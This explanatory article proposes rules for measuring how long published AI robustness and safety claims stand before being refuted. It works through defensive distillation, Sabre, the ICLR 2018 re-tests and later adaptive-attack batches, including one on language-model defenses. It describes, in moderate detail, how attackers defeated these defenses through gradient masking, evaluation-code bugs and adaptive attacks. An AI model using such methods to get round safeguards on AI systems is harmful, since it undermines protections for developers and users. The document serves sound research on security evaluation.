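# Measuring the lag between a published AI safety claim and its refutation

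## What a safety claim is and what it means to refute one

Researchers in AI safety and machine learning security often publish methods for protecting AI systems against attack or misuse. Some of these methods fail once somebody else tests them properly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that most papers proposing a defense in that field are "quickly shown to be incorrect". "Quickly" is a well-informed impression, and replacing it with a number of days requires dated claims, dated refutations, and definitions strict enough that two people would match the same refutations to the same claims.

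A safety claim is a published, testable statement that a method gives an AI system a protective property under stated conditions. A refutation is public evidence that the property fails, or is much weaker than stated, under those conditions. The lag is the number of days from the first public version of the claim to the first public version of the refutation. For most papers, the first public version is a preprint, which is posted online before or without peer review.

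A safety claim here must be testable, meaning that an experiment could contradict it. One example is "An attacker who changes at most 112 pixels of an image will succeed less than 1% of the time." This requirement excludes statements such as "Our system is safe."

### Four kinds of claim

The oldest of the four literatures concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) get them wrong. For example, a person may still see a 7 in an altered image that a network labels a 1. Researchers who make a robustness claim say that their way of training or filtering makes such alterations fail. They measure this by attacking the classifier on test images and counting how many it still labels correctly.

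Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. A person may want their records removed, or a developer may not want a chatbot to know about weapons. Researchers typically test the model on the removed material, where its score should fall to chance, and on unrelated material, where its score should not drop.

Concept erasure is narrower because it removes a single concept, such as an artist's style or a gender signal, from an image generator or from a model's internal representations (the lists of numbers in which the model encodes its input). Researchers test an image generator by counting how often the concept still appears in its pictures. For representations, they train a small separate classifier to recover the concept and check whether it does better than chance.

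A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a developer places in generated text or images so that others can detect their origin. A watermarking claim usually has two parts, that a detector can find the signal and that the signal survives editing. The usual measure of survival is the share of marked items the detector still recognizes after editing, at a fixed rate of false alarms on unmarked items.

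All of these are claims that something cannot happen, so they are hard to support by experiment. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. They give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the tester would almost always see the same result as with a system that never fails.

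### Threat models, measures and adaptive attacks

A threat model states what an attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they may use. Without one, a robustness claim is either impossible to test or trivially false, since an attacker who may replace the whole image can fool any classifier. For images, the usual limit is that an altered image $x'$ must satisfy $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original, $D$ measures the distance between the two images and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. Three measures are common: $L_0$ counts the pixels changed, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

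Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a classifier still labels correctly while under attack. In the ideal case that means every attack the threat model allows:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } D(x,x') \le \epsilon \,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $y$ the correct label. Nobody can try every $x'$, so researchers run the best attack they have and report the accuracy that remains. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack gets the result the defense is meant to prevent. The rate means little unless the budget is reported with it because, as Carlini (2018) points out in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, an attacker with no limit on the size of the change should always reach 100%.

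A refutation must also stay within the claim's threat model. If researchers claim that a defense is robust to $L_2$ changes of size 1.5 or less, a successful attack of some other type is useful research, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break, because nobody promised protection against it.

Within those limits, the refuter may use any knowledge of the defense. An adaptive attack is a test designed against one particular defense by someone who knows how it works. Carlini explains the need for it with a toy cipher. If the best encryption shifted each letter forward by 13 places, and the known attack shifted it back by 13, a designer who switched to 14 would defeat every published attack but gain no security. He adds that by 2018 researchers had posted over 200 papers on defenses, and that well over half of these defenses already stopped attackers limited to existing methods.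 Stopping such attackers is therefore very little evidence that a new defense is secure.

A safety claim has to hold even if the attacker knows how the defense works. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the design will leak, and they allow the defender to keep only a small, replaceable secret, such as an encryption key.

### Tested claims and proved claims

Most safety claims rest on tests. Researchers run some attacks, find that most of them fail, and report how often. A smaller number of claims rest on mathematical proof. In the robustness literature, such a proof is called a certificate, and it shows that no permitted change to a given input can alter the classifier's answer.

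Testing gives an upper bound on a defense's robust accuracy, because a better attack may find more inputs on which the defense fails. A proof gives a lower bound, called certified accuracy. RobustML, an online catalogue of published defenses, lists both figures for a 2019 method by Croce and colleagues. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the tested accuracy is 96.42% and the certified accuracy is 96.37%, so a stronger attack could lower the tested figure by at most 0.05 points if the proof is correct. On a similar collection of clothing images, the figures for the first 1,000 test images are 73.4% and 69.3%, which leaves room for a drop of up to 4.1 points under the same condition.

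Unlike other claims, a proved claim can be refuted only by finding a mistake in the proof or in the code that implements it, or by showing that the real system does not meet the proof's assumptions. Averaging the lags for proved claims and other claims together would muddle the result, because a sound proof cannot be refuted and so has no lag to measure.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case in the robustness literature shows how these pieces fit together. In November 2015 Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a training method that they called defensive distillation. It works on the last layer of a network, the softmax, which turns raw class scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

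$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and raising it flattens the probabilities. The defender first trains a network at a high temperature, then uses its output to relabel the training images. A label that was "7" might become "60% 7, 40% 1". The defender then trains a second network of the same shape on the new labels, at the same high temperature, and sets $T$ back to 1 when using it.

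The attacks of the time relied on gradients, which measure how strongly the network's output reacts to a change in each pixel. Defensive distillation shrank those gradients by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother, and so harder to fool, and their measurements seemed to support this. In the March 2016 revision of their paper, the success rate of their attack falls from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. They offered the theory as a first step and said explicitly that it was not a definitive argument. But the success rates were a testable claim, and RobustML records the claim for MNIST as 0.45% attack success with at most 112 pixels changed.

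In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the defense gave no real protection. They rebuilt the same nine-layer network, trained it on MNIST at $T = 100$, the hardest setting to attack, and adapted the attack that Papernot's group had used. The adapted attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, about 4.7% of the picture. Against an undefended network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. This comparison gives no sign that distillation helped, though Carlini and Wagner warn that it is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

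They explain that a network trained at temperature 100 learns to produce raw scores about 100 times larger, to make up for the division by $T$. When $T$ is set back to 1, the softmax receives these very large scores and assigns nearly all the probability to one class. The gradients become so small that a computer rounds them to zero. An attack that relies on those gradients then fails, even though images that fool the network still exist, about as close to the original images as before.

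This meets the definition of a refutation because Carlini and Wagner used the same dataset, architecture and method of counting changes, and changed far fewer than 112 pixels on average.

In August, Carlini and Wagner followed up with a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced three new attacks, one for each distance measure. All three succeeded on 100% of images against a distilled MNIST network. In the first version of the paper, fooling the distilled network took changes 20% larger by $L_2$, 40% larger by $L_0$ and more than twice as large by $L_\infty$ compared with an undistilled network. Carlini and Wagner granted that distillation had added "at least some security", but still judged the network insecure because the changes were too small to see. In a later revision, with new models and with CIFAR-10 added, they found that distillation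 had "added almost no value". The July verdict, "no more resistant", was therefore slightly stronger than the first August results support, but the claimed 0.45% attack success rate is refuted either way. The July paper covers only the MNIST half of the original claim.

The lag depends on which date it is measured from. Papernot's group posted their preprint on 14 November 2015 and later presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference. Their slides are dated 24 May 2016. The July refutation is undated, but the preprint index gives 14 July 2016, which could be off by a day. The refutation therefore came 243 days after the preprint and 51 days after the talk. Lag here runs from the first public version, so it is 243 days for this pair. Treating the more famous August paper as the refutation would add about a month.

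### What the lag measures

During those 243 days, anyone who read the paper had good reason to believe something false. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that the field had regarded the defense as unbeatable.

A developer who chose it in that period got a network that an informed attacker could fool almost every time, and researchers who built on it carried the error into their own work.

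Some researchers also kept trusting the method after it was refuted. Five days later Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that it stops an older attack, the fast gradient sign method, cutting its success from 88.03% to under 1.5%. They do not cite the July refutation, though they had little time to revise their report. Their result holds up, since Carlini and Wagner also found that this attack fails on distilled networks, but it doesn't show that the method stops an attack adapted to it. In January 2018 a survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), still credited the method with improving resilience and noted only that the newer attacks "are claimed to be successful" against it. Two years later, *AI-Powered GUI Attack and Its Defensive Methods* (2020) introduced it as a "powerful method" before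 mentioning the refutation. The lag is therefore closer to the minimum time people rely on a false claim than to the total time.

The lag also provides no information about claims that nobody has refuted. If someone had collected data on 1 July 2016, they would have recorded defensive distillation as a claim that had stood for 230 days. Statisticians call such an entry censored, because its final lag is unknown when data collection stops. A true claim would have looked the same, and so would a false one that no capable attacker had tested. Attackers choose their targets, and a prominent defense draws more of them than an obscure one, so a short lag can reflect attention as much as weakness.

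## Rules for recording a claim, its refutation and their dates

Defensive distillation has a clear lag of 243 days because its designers reported one headline number and both sides posted dated preprints. Few pairs are that simple. Sabre, a defense for image classifiers published in 2024, went through four versions and was broken four times. Its lag could be anywhere from minus 14 to 389 days, depending on which dates a researcher picks. Coders, the people who fill in the dataset, therefore need written rules before they start. The rules are good enough when two coders working independently produce nearly the same rows.

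### One row for each claim

Each row should hold one claim, because a paper can be wrong about one dataset and right about another, and refuters rarely test everything. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defenses that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. When a defense claimed robustness on both MNIST (handwritten digits) and a larger dataset, the study attacked it only on the larger one. A coder who records whole papers would mark such a defense as broken on both datasets, even though the study did not test the MNIST claim. The row for that claim should stay open.

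The table below lists the fields, with one claim from *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) as an example. *Sabre* proposes filtering adversarial noise out of an image and reconstructing the image before classifying it.

| Field | What the coder enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Name, version and anything combined with it | Sabre, original version |
| Property | What the method should prevent | Altered digits fooling the classifier |
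| Threat model | The attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes | Any wrong label; each pixel may change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Dataset | The data behind the stated number | MNIST |
| Metric | The measure, in the designers' own terms | Robust accuracy |
| Stated number | The value, and where it appears | Over 60%, or about 92.66% |
| Unprotected value | The same metric without the method | At most about 10% |
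| Support | Tests or a proof | Tests |
| Dates | Every start and end date the coder can find, each with its source | Below |

The example has two stated numbers because the coder took both from the refuter. Carlini's blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024) gives Sabre's claimed accuracy as over 60%, while his attack paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), gives it as about 92.66%. Both can be true, but two coders who copied from different places would enter values more than 30 points apart. Coders should take the number from the claimants' own paper and add a note if they had to read it off a graph.

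Coders also need to take care with the method field. The designers of four of the nine defenses in the ICLR study recommended combining their method with adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images. Athalye and colleagues list the results for each of these methods alone in their summary table and give the combined results elsewhere. A coder who copied a 0% from that table into a row for the combined method would record a refutation that nobody had reported.

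Coders should record the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which Carlini and colleagues treat as separate parts of the threat model. Goals are the easiest to forget. The designers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. If so, someone who makes the detector flag a harmless program has found a fault but has not refuted a claim about malicious ones.

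Coders should complete all these fields before they look for refutations. A coder who knows how a defense failed will tend to word the claim so that the failure refutes it. The easiest safeguard is to have one person record the claims and another search for the refutations.

### Choosing the two dates

A claim becomes public in stages, and so does its refutation. Each possible date answers a different question.

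| Date | What a lag based on it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *Start: first public version* | How long readers could rely on the claim | Hard to find if there was no preprint |
| *Start: submission* | Time since the designers wrote up their tests | Usually private |
| *Start: acceptance* | Time since reviewers approved the paper | Often private |
| *Start: code release* | How long others could test the method cheaply | Code may be late, incomplete or missing |
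| *Start: conference* | Time since the formal presentation | Can fall months after the claim became public |
| *End: private notice* | How long somebody took to find the flaw | Rarely dated in public |
| *End: talk or blog post* | How long the public went without a warning | Authors edit posts, and talks may leave no record |
| *End: first preprint of the refutation* | How long the public went without a written test | Misses earlier posts |
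| *End: formal publication* | How long reviewers took to approve the refutation | Some refuters never seek it |
| *End: acknowledgement* | How long the designers took to accept the result | Many never respond |

The main pair of dates should be those on which the claim and the refutation first became public, as in the definition of the lag. They mark the period in which an outsider could read the claim but had no public evidence against it. A preprint, a post or a recorded talk can serve as the refutation if it has enough detail for others to check the result, but a conference remark that a defense "looks broken" does not qualify.

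Conference dates are easy to find, but they can be much later than the date a paper became public. The 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had three submission deadlines, in April, August and December 2023, for one meeting in May 2024. Under its rules, authors had to deliver their final paper within a month of acceptance, and the publisher then put it online at once, free to read. A paper from the first round could therefore be public long before the meeting. Authors could also post preprints during review. Dates that coders copy from later papers can also be too late. Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* dates an earlier defense, ME-Net, to December 2019, but the preprint it cites has an index number from May of that year. Copying the December date would shorten any lag for ME-Net by about seven months.

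The date of private notice best indicates how hard a flaw was to find. In *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2020) posted a recording of himself breaking a defense whose designers had sent him their code. The session took about two and a half hours. A lag of several months may therefore consist mostly of the time before anyone tried an attack.

Private notice can also lengthen the public lag. For vulnerabilities in deployed systems, the symposium's organizers consider it reasonable to wait 45 to 90 days between telling those affected and publishing. A refuter who follows that advice adds up to three months to the lag, during which the public has no warning of a flaw already found. Where the dates of private notice and publication both exist, the coder should record both, so that an analyst can separate the time spent finding the flaw from the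 time spent waiting to publish.

The dates of code release and the conference are useful checks on the start date, and the dates of private notice and acknowledgement are useful checks on the end date. Analysts should compare the lag calculated with each of these dates to the main lag on the same set of claims. Otherwise, a difference might only mean that designers who release code make different kinds of claims.

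Some dates will remain uncertain. For example, "six weeks ago" in a post dated 6 May means about 25 March, give or take a few days. The coder should enter the earliest and latest possible dates and let the analyst decide how to handle the range, because a guessed midpoint in a spreadsheet looks as exact as a known date.

### How much has to fail

Refuters use "broken" for anything from a dent to a collapse, so coders need a number. A convenient one is the share of the claimed protection that disappears:

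$$\text{share lost} = \frac{c - r}{c - b}$$

Here $c$ is the claimed value, $r$ is the value the refuter found, and $b$ is the unprotected value, which the same system reaches under the same attack without the defense. The formula works for both robust accuracy, where higher is better, and attack success rate, where lower is better. A share of 0 means the claim held up, and a share of 1 means the defense did nothing, as with defensive distillation.

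A reasonable convention is to call a refutation full if the share lost is at least 80%, and partial if it is at least 20% but below 80%. A smaller share does not count as a refutation, since it can come from random variation or from rebuilding the system slightly differently.

The ICLR results test these limits. Athalye and colleagues reported that they had circumvented six defenses completely and one partially, each in its own threat model. The partially circumvented defense kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. If $b$ is zero, the share lost is above 20% and at most 45% for any claim from 69% to 100%, so the convention matches their verdict in that range. Another defense kept 15% accuracy, and its designers had claimed only 16%. The share lost is about 6%, and Athalye and colleagues likewise say they could not reduce the claim.

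A stricter limit for full refutations could exclude a defense that was completely circumvented. One of the six such defenses kept 9% accuracy. If an attack had to remove 90% of the claimed accuracy, this result would count as full only if the original claim was at least 90%. With a limit of 80%, a claim of 45% is enough.

Sabre is a borderline case for the lower limit. After the first break, Diallo and Patras revised the defense, and Carlini attacked the revision with a success rate of only 21% on MNIST. That leaves about 79% accuracy if the rate covers all test images. With $b$ at zero, the share lost reaches the 20% limit only if the claimed accuracy was at least 98.75%. If the limit were 10%, a claimed accuracy of 88% would be enough for a partial refutation.

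But the answer depends even more on $b$. Suppose the claimed accuracy was 95% and an undefended network would keep 60% against the same attack. The share lost is 16/35, or 46%, and the refutation is partial. If the undefended network would keep 79%, the defense adds nothing and the refutation is full. Coders should therefore look for an undefended result in the same study, and flag the row whenever they have to assume $b$ is zero. They should go by the figures even when the refuter calls the defense broken. Because the limits are a convention, analysts should repeat their main result with limits of 10% and 90%.

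The formula is too lenient on claims of near-perfect protection. If designers claim that attacks succeed at most 1% of the time and a refuter reaches 15%, the share lost is only 14%, yet an attacker with a few dozen tries will almost certainly get through. A second rule can catch such cases by counting a refutation as at least partial if failures are at least ten times as common as stated and at least five percentage points more common.

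If a result falls outside the claim's threat model, the coder marks it as out of scope, whatever its size, and records its date but computes no lag. A result is out of scope if the refuter had an advantage that the claim ruled out. If a defense is claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, a successful attack without that access still counts, because the refuter had less to work with. But an attack with full access doesn't refute a claim of security only against attackers without it. Athalye and colleagues left out one ICLR defense for this reason.

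### Revisions, early refutations and replies

Preprints and blog posts can change after publication, so coders should save a copy of each version and date each result by the version in which it first appears. Carlini's attack paper on Sabre has three versions, dated 6 May, 27 May and 1 July 2024. His blog post is dated 6 May, but he later added material about a third break, so a reader today could easily date that break three weeks too early.

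If the figures in a refutation change between versions, the coder uses the date of the first version that passes the 20% limit. A result that starts as partial and becomes full in a later version gets a date for each verdict. If a correction lowers the share lost to below 20%, the coder marks the refutation as withdrawn and reopens the claim. When claimants narrow their threat model after a break, the original claim stays refuted and the coder enters the narrower one as a new row.

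Some claims are refuted before their formal publication. When Carlini posted his screen recording on 15 September 2020, the defense he had broken was still due to appear at CCS 2020, another large security conference. If the lag were measured from the conference date, it would be negative, and an analyst might delete the pair as an error. Deleting such pairs removes some of the fastest refutations and makes the typical lag look longer. Measuring from the claim's first public version avoids most of this problem. If the claim had no public version when the refutation appeared, the pair belongs in a separate list, because no outsider could have relied on the claim.

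A refuter can also be wrong, but a reply from the claimants should change the verdict only if it shows that the refuter broke the claim's conditions, for example by exceeding the permitted change or testing a faulty copy of the method. Until an experiment settles the point, the coder marks the refutation as disputed and keeps its date, and the analyst reports results with and without disputed rows. If the claimants respond by changing the method, they have made a new claim.

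This problem is harder when claimants say that the refuter tested incomplete code. A component missing from both the paper and the released code cannot be part of the published claim, because readers had only those two sources, even if the claimants' own figures came from a fuller system. Carlini tells Sabre's designers that if the missing component matters, the paper should have described it, and if it doesn't, the defense fails without it.

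### Sabre, date by date

At least one of Sabre's claims needed no attack to refute it. MNIST pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so every pixel is within 0.5 of medium gray. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 can therefore turn every digit into the same plain gray square. The classifier then has nothing to go on, and the best it can do is give the label of the most common digit:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \max_k \Pr(y = k) \approx 0.1$$

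The claim of over 60% is thus impossible for any classifier. Even with $b$ at zero, the share lost is at least 83% for a claim of 60% and 89% for one of 92.66%, so the refutation is full. (A 90% limit would have made this a partial refutation, which is absurd for a claim that cannot be true.)

Carlini also points to a result in which the defense reached 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. An attacker can always leave the image alone, so the true accuracy under attack can't be higher than the accuracy without one. Diallo and Patras replied that their method had removed noise from the images. Carlini answered that doing nothing would then be a stronger attack than the ones they had used. He is right that the test was faulty, but on its own this only lowers the highest possible accuracy under attack from 94% to 83%, a share of 12% if $b$ is zero. Under these rules, the result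 is a warning sign and not a refutation.

The start date is the least certain part of the record. The paper's bibliographic entry gives the year but no day. If the paper first became public through the symposium, it cannot have appeared before the first deadline on 13 April 2023. Diallo and Patras must have released their code before about 25 March 2024, because Carlini had attacked two versions of it by then.

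Carlini found the first bug in the code that the researchers had used to test the defense. The bug hid the information that an attack needs, so the attack failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. Correcting one line reduced the robust accuracy to 0%. Carlini told the researchers privately, on a date he does not give. They replied that the original release had been incomplete and released new code, with a component that the paper did not mention. The new code also had a bug, and changing one line again produced what Carlini calls a second break.

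He sent them that attack around 25 March. They answered that the revision needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Over the next six weeks he emailed them six times for a description or code and asked the symposium's program chairs to help, without result. On 6 May he published the blog post and the first version of his paper, two weeks before the symposium opened on 20 May.

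The designers sent a second revision in late May, after the symposium, with more changes that the paper did not describe. Carlini broke it the same day by disabling one line. His post gives both 27 May and 28 May as the date of the break, but he submitted the second version of the attack paper on 27 May, so that is the better date. A third revision followed on 4 June, and he reported breaking it in the 1 July version of the attack paper.

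The dispute touches at least six claims, five of which get a lag:

| Claim | Available from | Public refutation | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, MNIST, changes up to 0.5 | 13 April 2023 to 25 March 2024 | 6 May 2024 | 42 to 389 |
| Original, in the designers' own test code | 13 April 2023 to 25 March 2024 | 6 May 2024 | 42 to 389 |
| First revision, CIFAR-10 | By 25 March 2024 | 6 May 2024 | At least 42 |
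| First revision, MNIST | By 25 March 2024 | Borderline | None unless $b$ is high |
| Second revision | 27 May 2024 | 27 May 2024 | 0 |
| Third revision | 4 June 2024 | 1 July 2024 | 27 |

The upper figure of 389 days assumes there was no earlier preprint. The lower one assumes the original code was public when Carlini tested it.

Pooling all five lags would count one dispute five times, and the only exact values would be 0 and 27 days. Both come from a refuter who already knew the code and was waiting for the next version, a very different situation from that of a new defense nobody has examined. Coders should therefore link a method and its revisions as one family, and the main analysis should use only the original claim's lag from each family. For Sabre, this lag is between 42 and 389 days.

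The lag depends heavily on which dates are used. It is minus 14 days if measured from the conference, and 389, 277 or 152 days if measured from submission, depending on which of the three deadlines the designers met. If measured to private notice, the lag would be at least 42 days shorter than the main one, because Carlini had reported both early breaks by 25 March.

### Measuring agreement between coders

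Two coders should work through the same sample of papers independently, and the team should measure their agreement at each step, because errors at one step carry over into the next. The first step is finding the claims. If one coder lists 50 claims, the other lists 48, and 42 appear on both lists, they agree on 42 of the 56 distinct claims, or 75%. Low agreement at this step usually means the rule for splitting a paper into claims is too vague.

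The second step is the verdict. Simple percentage agreement flatters the coders, because two people who both write "full" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each coder assigned verdicts at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two coders judge 100 pairs as full, partial or neither. The first uses these verdicts 56, 22 and 22 times, the second 56, 24 and 20 times, and they agree on 81 pairs. Chance agreement is then

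$$p_e = 0.56 \times 0.56 + 0.22 \times 0.24 + 0.22 \times 0.20 \approx 0.41$$

and kappa is $(0.81 - 0.41)/(1 - 0.41)$, or about 0.68. A common rule of thumb treats values above 0.8 as strong and values below about 0.67 as too weak to build on, so these coders would just scrape through. Kappa can be low even when agreement is high if nearly all the verdicts are the same, so the team should publish the full table of verdicts alongside it.

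Dates need a different measure of agreement. The team can report how often the coders chose the same day, how often their dates were within a week of each other, and the median gap between their dates. For Sabre's third break, the coders might differ by one day, which hardly matters. They could differ by months if one used the conference date for the original claim and the other found an earlier public version. Averaging the two dates would hide the problem, so a third person should check the sources and decide.

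The most damaging error is for both coders to miss a refutation, because the claim then appears to have survived. The overlap between their searches gives a rough estimate of how many they missed. If the first coder finds 40 refuted claims, the second finds 36, and 32 are on both lists, the estimated total is $40 \times 36 / 32 = 45$. Together they found 44, so about one is missing. This calculation assumes that the searches are independent, but both coders will probably use the same search engines and follow the same citations. They will therefore tend to miss the same obscure refutations, so the true number missed is likely to be higher.

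A trial on about 20 papers will expose most of the vague rules. The team can then rewrite them, but it should use papers that neither coder has seen to measure the agreement it reports. Otherwise the figure would partly reflect how well the coders remember their earlier arguments.

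## Batch re-evaluations of robustness defenses

In a batch re-evaluation, one team tests many published defenses and reports all the results on one date. The report includes the defenses that survive as well as those that fail, so readers can calculate what share failed. Separate refutations, like those of defensive distillation and Sabre, each exist because somebody thought that particular defense was worth attacking. Readers cannot calculate the share that failed from these, because nobody knows how many failed attacks went unreported.

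Four batches published between 2017 and 2025 cover 44 defenses, and the testers broke 42 of them at least in part. That count depends on which defenses the testers picked. The lags are harder to interpret than the count because every defense in a batch has the same end date.

### How the teams chose their defenses

By 2017, many researchers had given up on labeling adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) selected the first seven papers released on detection, which contained ten methods in total. This rule leaves little room for picking easy targets. Someone else could rebuild the list from publication dates, though people might disagree about what counts as a detection paper.

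Athalye and colleagues selected the ICLR 2018 defenses that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network and that offered no proof. In their slides, they count 13 defense papers at the conference, nine of them in scope. In their paper, they name only three exclusions, two defenses with proofs and one that claimed security only against attackers without full access, which leaves one of the 13 unexplained. One of the nine is also an odd fit, because its designers proposed a way to characterize and detect adversarial examples and told the testers that they did not intend it as a defense.

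Choosing the 2020 batch involved more judgment. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 defenses that had been accepted at ICLR or two other leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. Each also had to illustrate some idea clearly. If two defenses rested on the same idea, or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, the team kept only one. They reported results for every defense they initially selected, which rules out dropping the ones that held, but that doesn't make the 13 a representative sample. In the blog post *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) describes them as defenses from the previous two years that "looked interesting", and estimates that researchers had submitted between 50 and 100 defenses to each of the most recent conferences.

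The newest batch has the loosest selection rule. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses for large language models. They looked for recent, well-known defenses that covered a wide range of techniques, and another team using the same criteria could easily choose a different 12.

These rules limit how far each result generalizes. The 2018 result covers nearly all the unproved, full-access defenses at one conference, and seven of the nine tested failed (78%). Across all 13 defense papers at the conference, the failure rate is at least 54%, because the batch did not include the other four. The 2020 and 2025 failure rates are 100%, but only among defenses that the testers picked. The batches are also tiny compared with the literature. Waseda University's *New pages* gives 13,697 entries for Carlini's list of adversarial example papers, which stopped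 updating in September 2025, though that list is not limited to defenses.

Carlini worked on all four batches, Wagner on the first two and Tramèr on the last two. This overlap makes it more plausible that each defense faced a comparable level of skill than if dozens of unrelated groups had done the refutations. But it also means that the batches aren't independent confirmations, because a blind spot shared by Carlini and his colleagues could affect all four.

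Two members of the 2025 team had helped create defenses that the team re-evaluated. Sitawarin co-designed StruQ, and Schulhoff wrote the guide to Prompt Sandwiching that the team cites. Neither had an obvious reason to make his own work look bad.

### What the testers found

Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors against three attackers. One did not know a detector was present, one knew everything about it, and one knew how the defender had trained it but could not see the finished detector. Six of the ten were significantly less effective than believed even against the attacker who did not know about them. The attacker with full knowledge got past all ten.

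A detector by Grosse and colleagues caught 98.5% of altered MNIST digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. Carlini and Wagner found this defense and a closely related one useless on CIFAR-10, but the designers had never claimed that they worked on that dataset. A coder would therefore record the MNIST result as the refutation and treat the CIFAR-10 result as out of scope.

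The detector that held up best adds randomness to the network, on the theory that its answer for an altered image will vary between runs. Carlini and Wagner call it the only one of the ten that is "not completely broken". It caught 75% of the unaware attacker's images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, but the fully informed attacker got past it 98% of the time. On MNIST, that took changes 80% larger than on an unprotected network, which a person might begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the changes were five times larger but still invisible.

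Results like these are awkward to code because they measure how far an image must change rather than how many images fail within a fixed limit. If the designers stated a limit, the coder needs to know how many attacks succeed below it, which can't be determined from an average. If they stated no limit, the only testable part of the claim is the detection rate. For the randomized detector, that rate falls to about 2%, from the 96% that Carlini and Wagner themselves measured on MNIST with older attacks. That would be a full refutation, even though the method made attacks harder.

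The ICLR 2018 batch is easier to code because most designers had claimed a specific accuracy against attacks within a specified perturbation limit. The table shows the claims for which Athalye and colleagues give both figures.

| Defense | Dataset | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
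| Input transformations, strongest version | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

PixelDefend, which tries to clean an image before the network classifies it, barely counts as fully refuted. With unprotected accuracy at zero, it lost 37 of 46 points, or 80.4% of its claimed protection, and the threshold for a full refutation is 80%. Athalye and colleagues also class it among the six defenses they circumvented completely.

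Thermometer encoding, which changes how the network reads pixel values, is a good example of why the unprotected value matters. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 30% of a claimed 80%. If the unprotected accuracy were zero, the share lost would be 63% and the refutation would be partial. But the right comparison is a network with adversarial training and no thermometer encoding, which keeps about 50%:

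$$\frac{80 - 30}{80 - 50} \approx 1.7$$

A share above 1 means the addition did harm. The designers claimed a gain of 30 points over adversarial training alone, but the re-test showed a loss of about 20. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in several of the 13 defenses they tested.

Three more of the nine defenses failed in whole or in part. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, fell to 0%. The detection method whose designers didn't call it a defense fell to 5%. Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator, was partially broken, keeping 55% on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues argue that the principle behind it offers no protection, and that flaws in how it works in practice hindered their best attack. A coder should still record 55%, since that is what they measured.

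Like defensive distillation, all seven of the defenses that failed made the network's gradients useless to an attacker, whether by accident or by design. The two defenses that held, adversarial training and cascade adversarial training, did not have this fault. They can be entered as claims that skilled attackers tried and failed to break, which is much better evidence than the mere absence of a refutation, all that most unrefuted claims have.

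Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defenses whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in the 2017 batch to one third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. Carlini counts ten of 13 in the 2020 batch, but all 13 still failed. Tramèr and colleagues aimed only to show that accuracy was well below the published figure, not to push it to zero, yet they brought most of the defenses down to the level of an undefended network. On the scale used here, that counts as a share lost of 1, regardless of the accuracy that remained.

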